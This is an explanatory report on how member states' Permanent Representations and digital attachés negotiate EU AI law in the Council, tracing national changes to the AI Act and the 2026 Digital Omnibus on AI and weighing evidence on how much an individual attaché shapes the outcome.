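# Working on AI policy at a member state's Permanent Representation to the EU

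## What a Permanent Representation does when the Council negotiates AI law

Each of the European Union's 27 member states has a diplomatic mission in Brussels called a Permanent Representation. Diplomats and officials from national ministries staff it, and much of their work is negotiating EU laws with their counterparts from other member states in the Council of the EU, where national governments are represented. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The Council and the directly elected European Parliament each amend it, and they must agree on one text before it can take effect. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, in force since August 2024, was made this way, as was its 2026 revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI.

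Someone who wants to shape AI laws from the inside can try to work for the Commission or the Parliament. Some career advice also suggests becoming a digital attaché, the official at a Permanent Representation who negotiates digital files, including AI. The evidence usually given is the AI Act. *Current paths to impact in EU AI Policy (Feb ’24)* (2024), a career guide, argued that the end of the Act's negotiation had shown that member states "can carry large power", pointed to resistance from France and others to rules for general-purpose AI models, and recommended a long career in an important national administration. This argument concerns the power of governments, and it is harder to show that attachés themselves have influence. A government can get its way in Brussels because a minister or a president wanted something, while the attaché did little more than pass on the position. Judging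 the attaché's influence requires knowing who is in the room at each stage and who writes the text.

### From the proposal to a Council position

A new proposal goes first to one of the Council's more than 150 working parties. Digital laws normally go to the Working Party on Telecommunications and Information Society (the Telecom working party), whose members read the draft line by line. Katrina Williams, the United Kingdom's last deputy permanent representative (2017 to 2020), writes in *The Politics and Practices of COREPER I* (2024) that this can take weeks or months, and that member states send attachés from their missions, civil servants from their capitals, or both. An official from the presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings for six months, runs the session, and Commission staff attend to explain their proposal. The main legislative item on the Telecom working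 party's agenda for 9 December 2025 was an "article-by-article examination" of a draft law on digital wallets for businesses (Council of the EU, *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda*, 2025).

The Commission writes the first text. The presidency then collects the delegations' reactions, issues a compromise text, and repeats the process. Any delegation may suggest wording, but the presidency decides what goes into the next version. This cycle moved quickly for the AI omnibus. The Commission made its proposal on 19 November 2025, and Cyprus, which then held the presidency, had a compromise text ready for discussion on 30 January 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council puts brakes on Commission’s ambitions to simplify AI Act*. The delegations responded with 226 pages of comments and amendments in a document dated 11 February, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments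 to omnibus on AI*. Two days later, the presidency explained its second text to them in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026).

Delegations took up the AI text in the Antici Group (Simplification), as the Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2026) for 30 January shows, and not in the Telecom working party. The presidency had announced this separate body in February 2025 to handle the Commission's simplification packages. Under the terms of reference in the Council of the EU's *Antici Group on simplification* (2025), each country normally sends one permanent delegate and one expert on the subject of the day. The expert can presumably be either a digital attaché or someone from the ministry at home. Someone who takes the post to work on AI may therefore find that a procedural decision has moved the year's most important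 AI file out of the attachés' usual working party.

Once a working party has settled what it can, the text goes up to the Committee of Permanent Representatives, or Coreper, which meets in two halves. Coreper II brings together the ambassadors who head the missions and handles the EU budget, foreign policy, and justice and home affairs. Coreper I brings together their deputies and handles nearly everything else, including digital files. Neither half reports to the other. The deputies usually meet at least once a week and can negotiate on behalf of their governments, according to the Council of the EU's *Coreper I*. The deputies' closest aides, known as the Mertens group, meet beforehand and sound out one another's positions. In the last week of November 2025, for instance, the group met on Tuesday to prepare the deputies' Wednesday and Friday meetings (Council of the EU, *Notice of meeting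 and provisional agenda*, 2025).

Ministers sit above Coreper, and those responsible for digital files normally meet as the Transport, Telecommunications and Energy Council. Only ministers can bind the Council, since Article 16 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* allows a minister to commit the government and cast its vote. According to EU Monitor's *Permanent Representatives Committee (PRC)*, Coreper takes no decisions in the legal sense, and ministers can reopen whatever it agrees. Ministers can settle the Council's position on a draft law, known as a general approach, but Coreper can instead give the presidency a negotiating mandate, which sets the limits within which it may negotiate with the Parliament. Coreper did this for the AI omnibus, when the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) went before Coreper I on 13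 March.

### Inside Coreper I

Williams's account is useful because outsiders rarely see Coreper I at work. Williams writes that the committee has around 200 open files at any one time, most of them draft laws or revisions of laws, and that an agenda can run to 30 items. Meetings often run late or all night, and the pressure is worst in June and December, when the outgoing presidency wants to finish its files. A deputy may spend an hour on whether a clause should say "would", "could" or "should", and then turn to something unrelated. Williams once took several minutes to explain how new limits on formaldehyde in the workplace would affect British funeral directors.

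The meeting is deliberately small. Each deputy may bring the Mertens aide and the relevant attaché from the mission. Experts from the capitals may attend working parties but not this meeting. By convention, participants don't report the discussion to the press or the public, although Williams concedes that Politico has become good at getting it out of them. The secrecy is meant to let governments try out concessions that would be painful for a minister to make in a live-streamed meeting.

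Both facts suggest that the attaché matters, because a deputy with 200 files can't master the detail of an AI law, and the attaché may be the only specialist on the national side present once the door closes. But according to Williams, before the meeting the deputy establishes with the ministries at home which points can be conceded, and ministers themselves sign off the most sensitive ones. A deputy can pursue at most three main objectives. A colleague once told Williams that negotiating in Coreper was easy and that the really difficult negotiations were with the capital.

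### Trilogues and the final vote

Once the Council has a position, it can negotiate with the Parliament. Negotiators now settle the final text of most laws in trilogues, which are closed meetings between the Council, Parliament and Commission. The deputy permanent representative of the country holding the presidency speaks for the Council, and the other 26 missions do not attend. The negotiators work from a table with four columns, one for each institution's text and a fourth for the compromise. *EU Decision-Making Masterclass* (Frois Fidalgo, 2026), a set of slides by a Council official speaking in a personal capacity, calls this table "supreme".

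Missions that are not in the negotiating room still have influence through the mandate. If the Parliament insists on something the mandate does not allow, the presidency has to go back to Coreper and ask it to widen the mandate. During the omnibus talks, the Council secretariat issued the Council of the EU's *Revised mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) on 17 April, five weeks after the first mandate. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). On 13 May, Coreper confirmed the agreement and authorised the presidency to write to the Parliament, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reported. The Parliament approved the deal on 16 June (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

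The last step was approval by ministers. On 22 June the Council's secretariat suggested that they adopt the text without debate, as an "A" item (Council of the EU, *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). They did so on 29 June, a little over seven months after the Commission's proposal. Williams puts the average for an EU law at 22 months.

### Counting votes

By Williams's estimate more than nine in ten Coreper I files fall under qualified majority voting, so negotiators count votes from the start, even when nobody calls one. The rules, as the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority* sets them out for proposals from the Commission, are these:

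- A qualified majority needs at least 55% of member states, which means 15 of the 27, and those states must represent at least 65% of the EU's population.
- A blocking minority must include at least four member states. If fewer than four vote against, the law passes even where the states in favour represent less than 65% of the population.
- An abstention counts as a vote against.

The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2025/2427* (2025) sets the population shares for 2026 at 18.47% for Germany, 15.18% for France and 13.19% for Italy. Together the three have nearly 47% of the population, well over the 35% that a blocking minority has to exceed, but they cannot block a law without a fourth state, even one as small as Malta, with 0.13%. The 13 smallest states have less than a tenth of the population, but they can also block a law if they all vote against it, because only 14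 states then remain in favour, one short of the threshold.

Williams writes that no proposal can progress unless two of the largest states support it. This holds as a rule of thumb, though not as strict arithmetic. Germany and France have 33.65% of the EU's population between them, so a law that both opposed would still pass if every other state supported it. But to block it they would need only two partners with a little more than 1.35% between them, such as Ireland and Estonia, and such partners are seldom hard to find. This explains why, as Williams observes, other delegations tend to wait and see what the largest states will do. An attaché from Berlin or Paris therefore starts with an advantage that a colleague from Ljubljana can't gain through skill.

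### The attaché's work

An attaché's first task on any file is to find out what the government wants. A law on AI concerns the ministries for the economy, justice, the interior and often health, and they may well disagree. After they discuss it, the attaché receives instructions setting out the position to defend in the next meeting. These don't always arrive in time. When the Cypriot presidency asked for written comments on its second omnibus text, delegations had eight days, from 18 to 26 February 2026. The Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) contains the replies of 21 governments. Germany called its views preliminary. Estonia wrote that it was still working on a clearly defined mandate, and entered a parliamentary scrutiny reservation, a formal note that its parliament had not yet examined the matter.

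These comments are the most tangible thing a delegation produces. The presidency circulates a table with its text on one side and space on the other for new wording and reasons, and forbids delegations to add rows. Some entries are broad, such as Finland's objection to any addition that might delay the law. Others propose exact wording, such as Denmark's clause to make guidance available at least six months before the rules on high-risk systems apply. An entry can also concern a single term. The Council of the EU's *IT comments "Draft Council Conclusions on the Future of Digital Policy* (2024) records Italy's request in March 2024 to put "digital sovereignty" back into a political statement on digital policy. The tables identify only countries, which is one reason it's hard to trace a sentence of EU law to an individual attaché.

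Attachés also attend meetings where there is no legal text to negotiate. On 23 September 2025, the telecom attachés met at ten in the morning in the Council's Justus Lipsius building. The first item in the Council of the EU's *Notice of meeting and provisional agenda* (2025) was the implementation of the AI Act. The Danish standards organisation gave a presentation, followed by the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, and the chair of the AI Board, where national authorities coordinate its application. The attachés then exchanged views. In the afternoon they turned to a recommendation on gender equality and AI from the Council of Europe (a separate human rights organisation), a Commission evaluation of the law on online platforms, and news from a trilogue on payment services. Their work that day was to listen, speak where their government had something to say, and send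 a report home.

Much of the rest of the work happens outside the meeting rooms. Before a file reaches Coreper I, the attaché briefs the deputy on which issues are still open and which countries might help. Negotiators from countries with similar views form like-minded groups, which differ from file to file. Williams attended five of these groups' meetings in one day in 2018, all to prepare for the following week's Coreper. Attachés hold similar meetings at their own level.

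Attachés also talk to the staff of members of the Parliament, who will be on the other side in the trilogue, and to lobbyists. Frois Fidalgo advises lobbyists to concentrate on working-party chairs and particular national representatives, and to bring finished amendments. In the same slides, Frois Fidalgo claims that influence at this level is often more effective than at the level of ministers, but this is an insider's judgement, given without figures. Frois Fidalgo also notes that negotiating mandates rest on strict instructions from the capitals, so the advice doesn't show that attachés make the decisions.

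### When the attaché's country holds the presidency

The Council presidency rotates among the 27 member states every six months, so each country holds it about once every thirteen and a half years. During its term, the country's digital attaché, or a colleague brought in for the purpose, chairs the working party, and a second official normally takes over the national seat. The chair plans the agenda, gives delegations the floor and drafts the compromise texts. According to Frois Fidalgo, a presidency can determine, among other things, which issues to group together and how fast a negotiation moves. Williams adds that it also chooses, less visibly, which files to advance, because it has more open files than it can finish. Its choice depends on whether it thinks a qualified majority is within reach.

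A presidency that used these powers openly for its own national position would lose the cooperation of the other missions, which it needs both to get a mandate and to have the final deal approved. Williams describes most presidencies as looking for the broadest agreement they can get, even where a bare majority would be enough. The chair therefore exerts influence mainly by choosing among wordings that a majority could accept, and through timing. Poland, Denmark and Cyprus held the presidency in turn from January 2025 to June 2026, and Ireland took over in July. Lithuania follows in January 2027 and Greece in July 2027.

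## What national governments changed in the AI Act, 2021 to 2026

The Commission proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, and the Council took more than nineteen months to agree on its own version. Four presidencies worked on it in the Telecom working party. Portugal opened the discussion, Slovenia rewrote the first seven articles, France redrafted the rest, and Czechia prepared the text that ministers adopted as a general approach on 6 December 2022. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) contains that text and summarises the changes.

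### The general approach of December 2022

| Subject | Commission, April 2021 | Council, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | Tied to an annex of techniques, which the Commission could update | Systems with some autonomy that use machine learning or logic- and knowledge-based approaches; no annex |
| High-risk uses | List includes deepfake detection by police, crime analytics and checks on travel documents | These three removed; critical digital infrastructure and life and health insurance added |
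| National security | Only exclusively military AI left out of the law | All military, defence and national security activities left out |
| Law enforcement | Police may identify people remotely in public in real time only for listed purposes | Purposes reworded; more leeway on testing and on confidential data |
| General-purpose AI | No specific rules | Some high-risk requirements, but only after the Commission has specified how they apply |

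The exclusion for national security matters most for the law's reach. It is also the change in the general approach that can be traced most clearly from the governments' first draft to the law in force. The Commission had excluded only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes", as quoted in ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022). Slovenia's draft of November 2021, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added national security and cited the treaty article that leaves this field to each member state. A year later the exclusion applied "regardless of the type of entity", so it covered a private contractor working for an intelligence service as well as the service itself. The final Act keeps this rule almost word for word (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Recital 24*).

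Governments also loosened the rules for police. Slovenia held a separate workshop on justice and home affairs in September 2021, and its draft allowed others acting on behalf of the police to use real-time biometric identification. The Czech text let police test AI on people without their consent where asking for it would make the test impossible. But the Council also tightened parts of the law. It extended the Commission's ban on social scoring, the rating of people by their behaviour, to private companies, and required certain public bodies to register the high-risk systems they use.

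The new definition, the shorter list of high-risk uses and a new filter were meant to keep ordinary software out of the law. The filter would exempt a system on the list from the high-risk rules if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision. The Council also took away the Commission's power to update the definition's annex alone, but let the Commission remove uses from the high-risk list as well as add them. Slovenia had earlier added systems that control emissions and pollution to that list, but they were gone by December 2022.

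Governments changed their approach to general-purpose AI several times. The Commission's draft didn't cover it, as the employers' federation BusinessEurope pointed out when it objected to the Council's plans. The draft sorted systems by their intended purpose, and a general-purpose system has no single purpose. Slovenia therefore wrote an article under which selling or using such a system would trigger none of the Act's requirements. France took the opposite approach. Agence Europe reported that on 17 May 2022 the Telecom working party discussed a French text that gave general-purpose systems their own definition, which included open-source software. By the summer, the draft applied selected high-risk requirements directly to these systems.

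Czechia kept the requirements but postponed them. Its draft of September 2022, a further Council of the EU *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), required the Commission to assess the impact and then specify how the requirements would apply in an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation. The general approach gave the Commission 18 months from the law's entry into force, and providers would not have to comply before the act applied. A committee of national officials votes on acts of this type, and according to the Council's summary, member states would "keep the final say". Providers could also avoid the rules by ruling out, in good faith, all high-risk uses in their instructions. According to the advocacy group Open Future, these provisions did not change between late September and the ministers' meeting in December. The Czech solution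 allowed governments to agree on a text without settling what the makers of these systems should have to do.

The Council's papers attribute this work to presidencies and delegations, never to individuals. Slovenia alone held eight working-party meetings on the file and collected written comments from 18 governments. In July 2022 the Czech chair gave delegations a paper with options on four disputed issues, including the definition of AI and the national security exclusion, and then wrote the most popular options into the next draft. On 18 November Coreper unanimously agreed to send the result to ministers "without any changes". The only person quoted in the press release, the Council of the EU's *Council of EU* (2022), is a minister, the Czech deputy prime minister Ivan Bartoš, who said that "we managed to achieve a delicate balance". Ministers seem to have had little left to settle. Roccia,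 in *A view from Brussels*, reports a clash between delegations at that meeting, but it was about cloud service certification.

### The dispute over foundation models

OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the ministers met, and the Czech compromise soon looked out of date. When the trilogues began in 2023, the Parliament wanted binding rules for foundation models, the large models that products like ChatGPT run on. Spain took over the presidency on 1 July and had to find out how far the other governments would move towards the Parliament's position.

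Before a working party meeting on 5 July, Agence Europe's *AI Act’, Presidency of EU Council sounds out Member States* described the options that Spain was expected to put to delegations on several disputed points. On one of them, the Parliament wanted anyone putting a high-risk system on the market to first hold a six-week consultation and then study the system's effects on fundamental rights. Spain might accept the study without the consultation. Attachés routinely tell the chair which concessions their capitals could accept before the next trilogue, which in this case was on 18 July.

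Spain proposed a tiered approach to foundation models, with stricter rules for those with the greatest impact. Negotiators made progress on the subject at the trilogue of 24 October, according to Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament*, and hoped to finish on 6 December.

In November France, Germany and Italy objected. Their joint paper called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", according to a Reuters report carried by Inquirer Technology, *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023). Euractiv (2023) added that the three did not want sanctions at first. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported their argument that the law should not introduce untested norms. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, which were building such models, had pressed for lighter rules. The news reports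 present the paper as an agreement between governments and do not identify who drafted or negotiated it.

Germany, France and Italy had a great deal of weight, but they could not block a law on their own. At the start of 2023 Germany had about 84 million inhabitants, France 68 million and Italy 59 million, which together made up 47% of the EU's 448 million. That was well above the 35% threshold for blocking a law, but a blocking minority also needs at least four states. Unless one more state joined the three, the other 24 governments could still have outvoted them with 53% of the population.

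Spain did not test this. At a technical meeting with the Parliament on 27 November, it made clear that it would not go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. The article names no fourth opponent, but a presidency that wants a deal can hardly take ministers a text that states with nearly half the EU's population oppose. The three governments had moved the Council's position without a vote, in little more than a week after their paper became public.

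The Parliament's negotiators would accept a code of conduct only alongside basic obligations for all providers, such as supplying technical information. For models that posed systemic risks, meaning risks large enough to affect the whole EU market, they wanted binding rules on testing, evaluation and cybersecurity. On Friday 1 December, Coreper approved a revised mandate for the last round of negotiations, as Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* reported. The article attributes the approval to the member states' "ambassadors", a word journalists often use for all of Coreper, including deputies.

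The trilogue opened on 6 December and produced a deal that week. The final Act sets binding duties for every provider of a general-purpose AI model, its term for a foundation model, and stricter ones for models with systemic risk. This is close to what Spain had proposed in October and the Parliament had demanded in November. The three governments therefore failed in their main aim, which was to keep such duties out of the law. They did get a code. The Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025, and a company can follow it to show that it complies with the Act, but a company that declines to sign must still obey the Act. The governments also got part of the period without sanctions they wanted, since the duties applied from August 2025 and the Commission could impose fines for breaking them only a year later. The joint paper did not necessarily cause this delay, because EU laws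 often phase in enforcement.

*Negotiating the EU AI Act* (Haziyev, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, attributes the Act's tiered rules for general-purpose AI to disputes between France and Germany over how far those rules should reach. It links the French position to a centralised state that wanted to build European champions, and the German one to a federal system and a more cautious approach to risk. These differences may be real, but in November 2023 both governments opposed the tiers. Haziyev worked from legislative texts, national strategies and public statements, which can show what a government wanted but not whether a minister, a ministry or an attaché brought about a particular concession.

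First-hand accounts might settle that question, but people who worked for the Parliament can give them more easily than people who worked for the Council. Laura Caroli was the lead technical negotiator for Brando Benifei, one of the two members who led the Parliament's work on the Act. She discussed the talks and their obstacles under her own name in an interview with IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Council's meetings were confidential, and press reports on the autumn of 2023 refer to "Paris", "Berlin" or "the presidency".

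Several governments tried to reopen the deal before they approved it. In January 2024 Belgium, which then held the Council presidency, presented the final text, and delegations asked about open-source models, exemptions and the date of entry into force. Mangin, in *EU Member States voice their concerns and questions before voting*, describes France as the leader of the doubters. France and Germany reportedly wanted to revisit the rules for general-purpose AI. France was also concerned about copyright, and some governments wanted a smaller role for the new AI Office. Coreper nevertheless approved the agreement on 2 February, and ministers adopted the Act on 21 May 2024.

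### The Digital Omnibus on AI

Less than two years later the same governments were revising the law. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 was supposed to simplify the Act and delay its rules for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Much of the 226 pages of comments that delegations sent in February 2026 asked for more safeguards than the Commission had proposed. Agence Europe went through them by country:

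- **Sensitive data.** The Commission wanted to let companies process more sensitive personal data in order to find bias in their systems. Austria and Luxembourg found the conditions too vague, and Portugal wanted companies to consult the national data protection authority each time. Only Sweden supported the Commission's wording without reservation.
- **Timing.** Several governments disliked a clause that would have let the Commission bring some obligations forward. Greece proposed December 2027 for all high-risk systems, and Czechia August 2028.
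- **Registration.** Companies that judged their own system not to be high-risk had to enter it in an EU database. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty. Most governments wanted it back in a simpler form, and only France openly supported abolition.
- **Training staff.** Austria, Poland and Bulgaria wanted to shift at least part of the duty to teach employees about AI from companies to public authorities. Spain, France, Belgium and Malta wanted companies to remain responsible.

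Coreper adopted the mandate on 13 March. According to Agence Europe's *EU27 approve negotiating mandate for revision of AI Act*, it curbed the Commission's ambitions, whereas the legal publisher Conventus Law describes it as broadly in line with the proposal. The two descriptions concern different parts of the text. Governments accepted the delay, which mattered most to business, but they had objected to much of the detail. Many of them got what they had asked for on timing. By April all three institutions had agreed on fixed dates: 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act itself, such as biometrics, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own EU safety laws.

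The Parliament adopted its position on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, and a quick deal seemed likely. The remaining dispute was about industrial AI. The centre-right European People's Party, the largest group in the Parliament, wanted to take most AI in machines and medical devices out of the Act and leave it to the safety laws for those products. It had an ally in the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who in April promised at the Hannover Messe, an industrial fair, to free industrial AI from the "restrictive framework of AI regulation".

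Merz's promise did not change the other governments' position at first. On 23 April, Table.Media's *Industrial AI* (2026) reported that the member states had rejected any weakening of the rules for industrial AI, knowing that this would lead to a conflict with the Parliament. The leader of the EU's largest member state was therefore closer to the Parliament's position than to the Council's. The EU AI Act Newsletter (2026) noted that Merz had also diverged from the junior partner in his coalition.

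The trilogue of 28 April failed after 12 hours, as Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported. The sides still disagreed about industrial AI and the details of a ban on "nudifier" apps, which use AI to make naked images of real people. The Parliament blamed the Council for refusing to compromise, according to Table.Media's *AI omnibus* (2026). An unnamed Cypriot official told Reuters only that "it was not possible to reach an agreement with the European Parliament", a statement also quoted in The Next Web's *EU and Parliament fail to agree on AI Act changes* (2026). Both sides needed to resume talks soon, because the high-risk rules would have taken effect on their original date if the talks had gone on past 2 August.

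They reached a deal on 7 May, and the Council gave way on one category of products, machinery. Machinery left the direct scope of the Act where it overlaps with the EU's machinery law, and the Commission may instead add health and safety requirements for AI under that law (IAPP, *EU agrees to amend AI Act, clarifies overlap with machinery rules*). Medical devices, toys and connected cars did not get the same exemption, and the Commission is to resolve their overlaps later through implementing acts, which Czechia had also used for general-purpose AI in 2022.

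Chancellor Merz's intervention probably helped to keep the machinery exemption on the agenda, but it can't have been enough by itself to secure it. IAPP writes that Germany "pushed hard" to limit the Act's effect on industry, and the timing fits. However, the Parliament's largest group had made the same demand and could hold up the deal. Merz had failed to persuade the other governments two weeks earlier, and they conceded only after the Parliament had let a trilogue collapse. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre also carries a report that links the exemption to calls from companies, including Siemens in Germany and ASML in the Netherlands. The exemption is much narrower than what Merz had promised.

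The last steps involved little politics. Coreper II, not Coreper I, cleared the vote on 24 June, and ministers for employment, social policy, health and consumer affairs adopted the omnibus in Luxembourg on 29 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026). Any formation of the Council can adopt a finished text, so a minister who voted for the omnibus may never have worked on AI. The EU published it as Regulation 2026/1744 on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), and it entered into force three days later, less than a week before the old deadline.

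Governments have since turned to the data omnibus, the part of the simplification package that deals with data. On 21 October 2026, during Ireland's presidency, they agreed on a Council position that would protect trade secrets, loosen data protection and make personal data available for training AI, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). In February, many of them had asked for stricter limits on sensitive data in the AI omnibus. The data omnibus still needs the Parliament's agreement.

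## How much influence an individual attaché has

National governments rewrote large parts of the AI Act, and their attachés sat through most of the meetings where this happened. Someone choosing a career needs to know something narrower: would another attaché in the same chair have come away with a different law? The case for these posts has three premises:

- Officials settle most of the text before it reaches ministers.
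- Attachés have some freedom within their instructions, or some say over what the instructions are.
- A more capable attaché gets a result that a less capable one would have missed.

### What ministers leave to officials

Career advice about the Council usually starts with the working parties, because national officials do most of the drafting there. A Council speaker's slides for the Public Affairs Council (2026), an association of lobbyists, support this by describing the agreement that ministers confirm as "often pre-negotiated".

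An estimate that circulated for years credited the committees below ministers with 85 to 90% of the Council's decisions. Häge's *Who Decides in the Council of the European Union?* found that ministers do more than this implies, and that their involvement varies considerably between policy areas. Häge's figures, as cited in Chelotti's *Analysing the Links between National Capitals and Brussels in EU Foreign Policy* (2013), attribute 43% of legislative acts to working parties, 22% to Coreper and 35% to ministers.

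A count of whole laws understates how much of the wording officials write. Ministers took up the AI Act in December 2022, but they adopted the text that Coreper had sent them. The count also doesn't show which points go up to ministers. Häge (2007) found in *Committee decision-making in the Council* that officials tend to decide only the less salient and more complex proposals. If the same is true of clauses within a law, attachés have the most say where ministers have no strong view or can't follow the detail. The AI Act has many such clauses. For instance, the filter for "purely accessory" systems helped to determine which companies would have the heaviest duties, and few ministers are likely to have had an opinion on its wording.

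Häge and Naurin (2013) expected trilogues to move decisions further down the Council's hierarchy, because the Council usually conducts these talks at the level of working parties and Coreper. They also expected the presidency to gain power over the other member states, since it controls the flow of information. If they were right on both counts, attachés have gained some power from ministers, but most have lost some to the presidency.

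### How tightly capitals hold their diplomats

The most detailed figures on instructions come from foreign policy. In 2008 Chelotti surveyed diplomats in the Council's foreign and defence policy committees, received 138 questionnaires (a 36% response rate) and interviewed 20 officials. Fewer than one in three said they always had a mandate from home, and 26% said they received one only a few times or never. Half did not feel restricted by their capital. About 40% said they regularly persuaded their administration to change a position, and 86% had seen this happen at least sometimes.

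Nine in ten of the diplomats called their capital an essential or fairly important source of information when they negotiated, and most talked to officials there every day. Much of their influence came from what they told those officials. They knew which positions the other delegations would accept, and they could report that an instruction was unrealistic before they had to defend it. A delegate who worked on civilian crisis management told Chelotti that instructions were "essentially based on proposals sent by the Permanent Representation". Another diplomat, quoted from older research, said of the ministry at home that "sometimes they just copy our reports into instructions".

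Experience seems to affect an attaché's influence more than nationality does. Larger states, which Chelotti measured by military capability, sent clearer, more detailed and more frequent instructions. But their diplomats did not report significantly less freedom once Chelotti accounted for other factors. Diplomats with the longest careers in EU affairs felt freest. One official explained that newcomers don't realise how much room they have until they get to know both Brussels and their own department. An attaché on a short posting may therefore leave just as they start to gain influence.

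There are two reasons to be cautious about applying these figures to AI law. The survey measured diplomats' own sense of their freedom, which may not be accurate. Also, foreign policy produces few laws, and a ministry may pay closer attention to a clause that will bind its own companies than to a joint statement on a distant conflict. Chelotti argues instead that control should be tightest in foreign policy, so any freedom found there is stronger evidence of freedom in other areas. The interviews give some support for applying the result to digital files. Diplomats most often set the position themselves when ministries at home disagreed, or when a subject was so technical that nobody in the capital had the time or knowledge to analyse it. AI legislation often meets both conditions.

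### Whether a better attaché gets a different law

Political scientists who study the Council compare what each government wanted at the start with what the final law says, and call a close match "bargaining success". For example, if a law could allow anything from no exceptions (0) to very wide ones (100) and ends up at 30, a government that wanted 20 has done better than one that wanted 80.

Arregui and Perarnaud (2021), in *Do member states' permanent representations matter for their bargaining success?*, used this measure to test whether the missions themselves make a difference. Their public dataset, which Perarnaud (2021) describes in more detail in *A step back to look ahead*, is based on 145 interviews in Brussels with national negotiators and EU officials. It covers 16 contested negotiations that ended between 2016 and 2019, all under qualified majority voting, including four on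 the EU's digital market. Interviewees identified the main disputes, placed every government on a scale for each, and estimated how much each government cared. They had to give evidence for their estimates.

To explain success, Arregui and Perarnaud looked beyond votes to what they call informal capacities, such as access to other actors, the abilities of individual negotiators and the efficiency of the bureaucracy behind them. In the wider research project, negotiators also answered questions, coded from 1 to 5, about how far their mission helped to shape the national position and how fast their government adopted one.

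They conclude that informal capacities "can partly shape legislative outcomes in the EU under certain conditions", namely how governments' preferences are distributed and how close they are to the voting thresholds. An able mission can do little if almost everyone already agrees or if its government is alone. It has most to gain when winning over a few more states would complete a majority or break up a blocking minority.

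This is the best available support for the third premise, but it supports only a weaker version. An effective mission also depends on a well-run ministry, a persuasive deputy and colleagues who know the Parliament, and the study doesn't separate the digital attaché's contribution from theirs. Insiders' judgements could also be biased, since people who have watched a government win may be inclined to call its negotiators effective.

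### The free flow of data

The clearest case of attachés making a difference is the negotiation of a 2018 regulation on non-personal data, such as readings from industrial machines. The regulation was meant to stop member states from requiring companies to store such data within their borders. Perarnaud reconstructed the negotiation from interviews.

Supporters of the law began pushing for it long before there was a text. In December 2016 sixteen heads of state and government wrote to Donald Tusk, then president of the European Council, asking for an end to these storage rules. France and Germany were opposed. France pressed the Commission to delay its proposal, and the Commission's internal quality-control board rejected the draft twice, in part because it also covered personal data and so overlapped with the EU's data protection law. The Commission published the proposal in September 2017.

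The dispute in the Council was about exceptions. France and Germany wanted them for public data and national security. Spain, Hungary, Austria and Greece supported them at first but cared less. Estonia, Denmark, Ireland, Czechia, Poland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom, then still a member, wanted as few exceptions as possible.

These eight coordinated through the digital like-minded group, an informal circle that met mostly at attaché level in Brussels. Danish and Estonian representatives had started it around 2015, and by 2019 it had 17 member states. It had no public presence. Its members went through compromise texts together and agreed on whom each should try to persuade. According to Perarnaud, this helped them contain French objections and break up a blocking minority.

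Spain's gradual change of position was essential to the result, probably because it brought the states that wanted exceptions down to the threshold for blocking a law. The six states had roughly 44% of the EU's population with Spain and about 35% without it. Germany agreed on its position only in the last stages of the Council's work, because its ministries and federal states took so long to coordinate. That left France and Germany little chance to plan together. In 2020, when Meyer asked about the case in *Dr. Trisha Meyer in conversation with Clément Perarnaud*, Perarnaud replied that the two largest states "appeared outmanoeuvred".

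The attachés had a lot of help. Sixteen leaders had already asked for the law, the Commission had written it the way the group wanted, and the technology industry was lobbying for it. Germany's slowness also helped, though the attachés had not caused it. The attachés themselves seem to have contributed timing and discipline, keeping the coalition together while their opponents were still working out what they wanted.

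The same group failed to act together on the copyright directive because its members disagreed. Perarnaud found that they used the group only when their positions were fairly similar. Attachés can coordinate governments that already agree, but they can seldom create that agreement.

Ministers formed their own version of this alliance after the attachés' group had already begun meeting. According to CEPA, a think tank, Ann Linde, Sweden's minister for EU affairs and trade, launched the Digital 9, or D9, in September 2016 after reading a Boston Consulting Group report that urged the most digitally advanced countries to band together. Perarnaud adds that Google had funded the report. Czechia and Poland joined a year later to form the D9+, partly because nine mostly small states did not have enough votes.

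*Power to the connected?* (Perarnaud, 2022) examined rules on electronic communications and on geoblocking, the practice of restricting online sales by country. There too, a government's ability to build coalitions could depend on its resources in Brussels and on how efficiently it coordinated its position.

### Where size and politics outweigh skill

Häge's *Bargaining power in informal decision-making* (2015) found that larger states put forward more positions than smaller ones in negotiations on an EU air quality law. In working parties as well as at higher levels, a position's chance of entering the text depended to an important degree on the size of the group supporting it. Even a clever amendment is therefore likely to fail without supporters, whoever drafted it. Finding supporters is thus a more useful skill than clever drafting, and an attaché from a small state can learn it.

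But being well connected may not be enough. Arregui and Perarnaud acknowledge that earlier studies comparing governments' success with their negotiators' networks found only a modest effect. This may be because contacts help only negotiators who also have a clear position early on. In 2017, Germany's attachés had plenty of contacts but no settled position to offer them.

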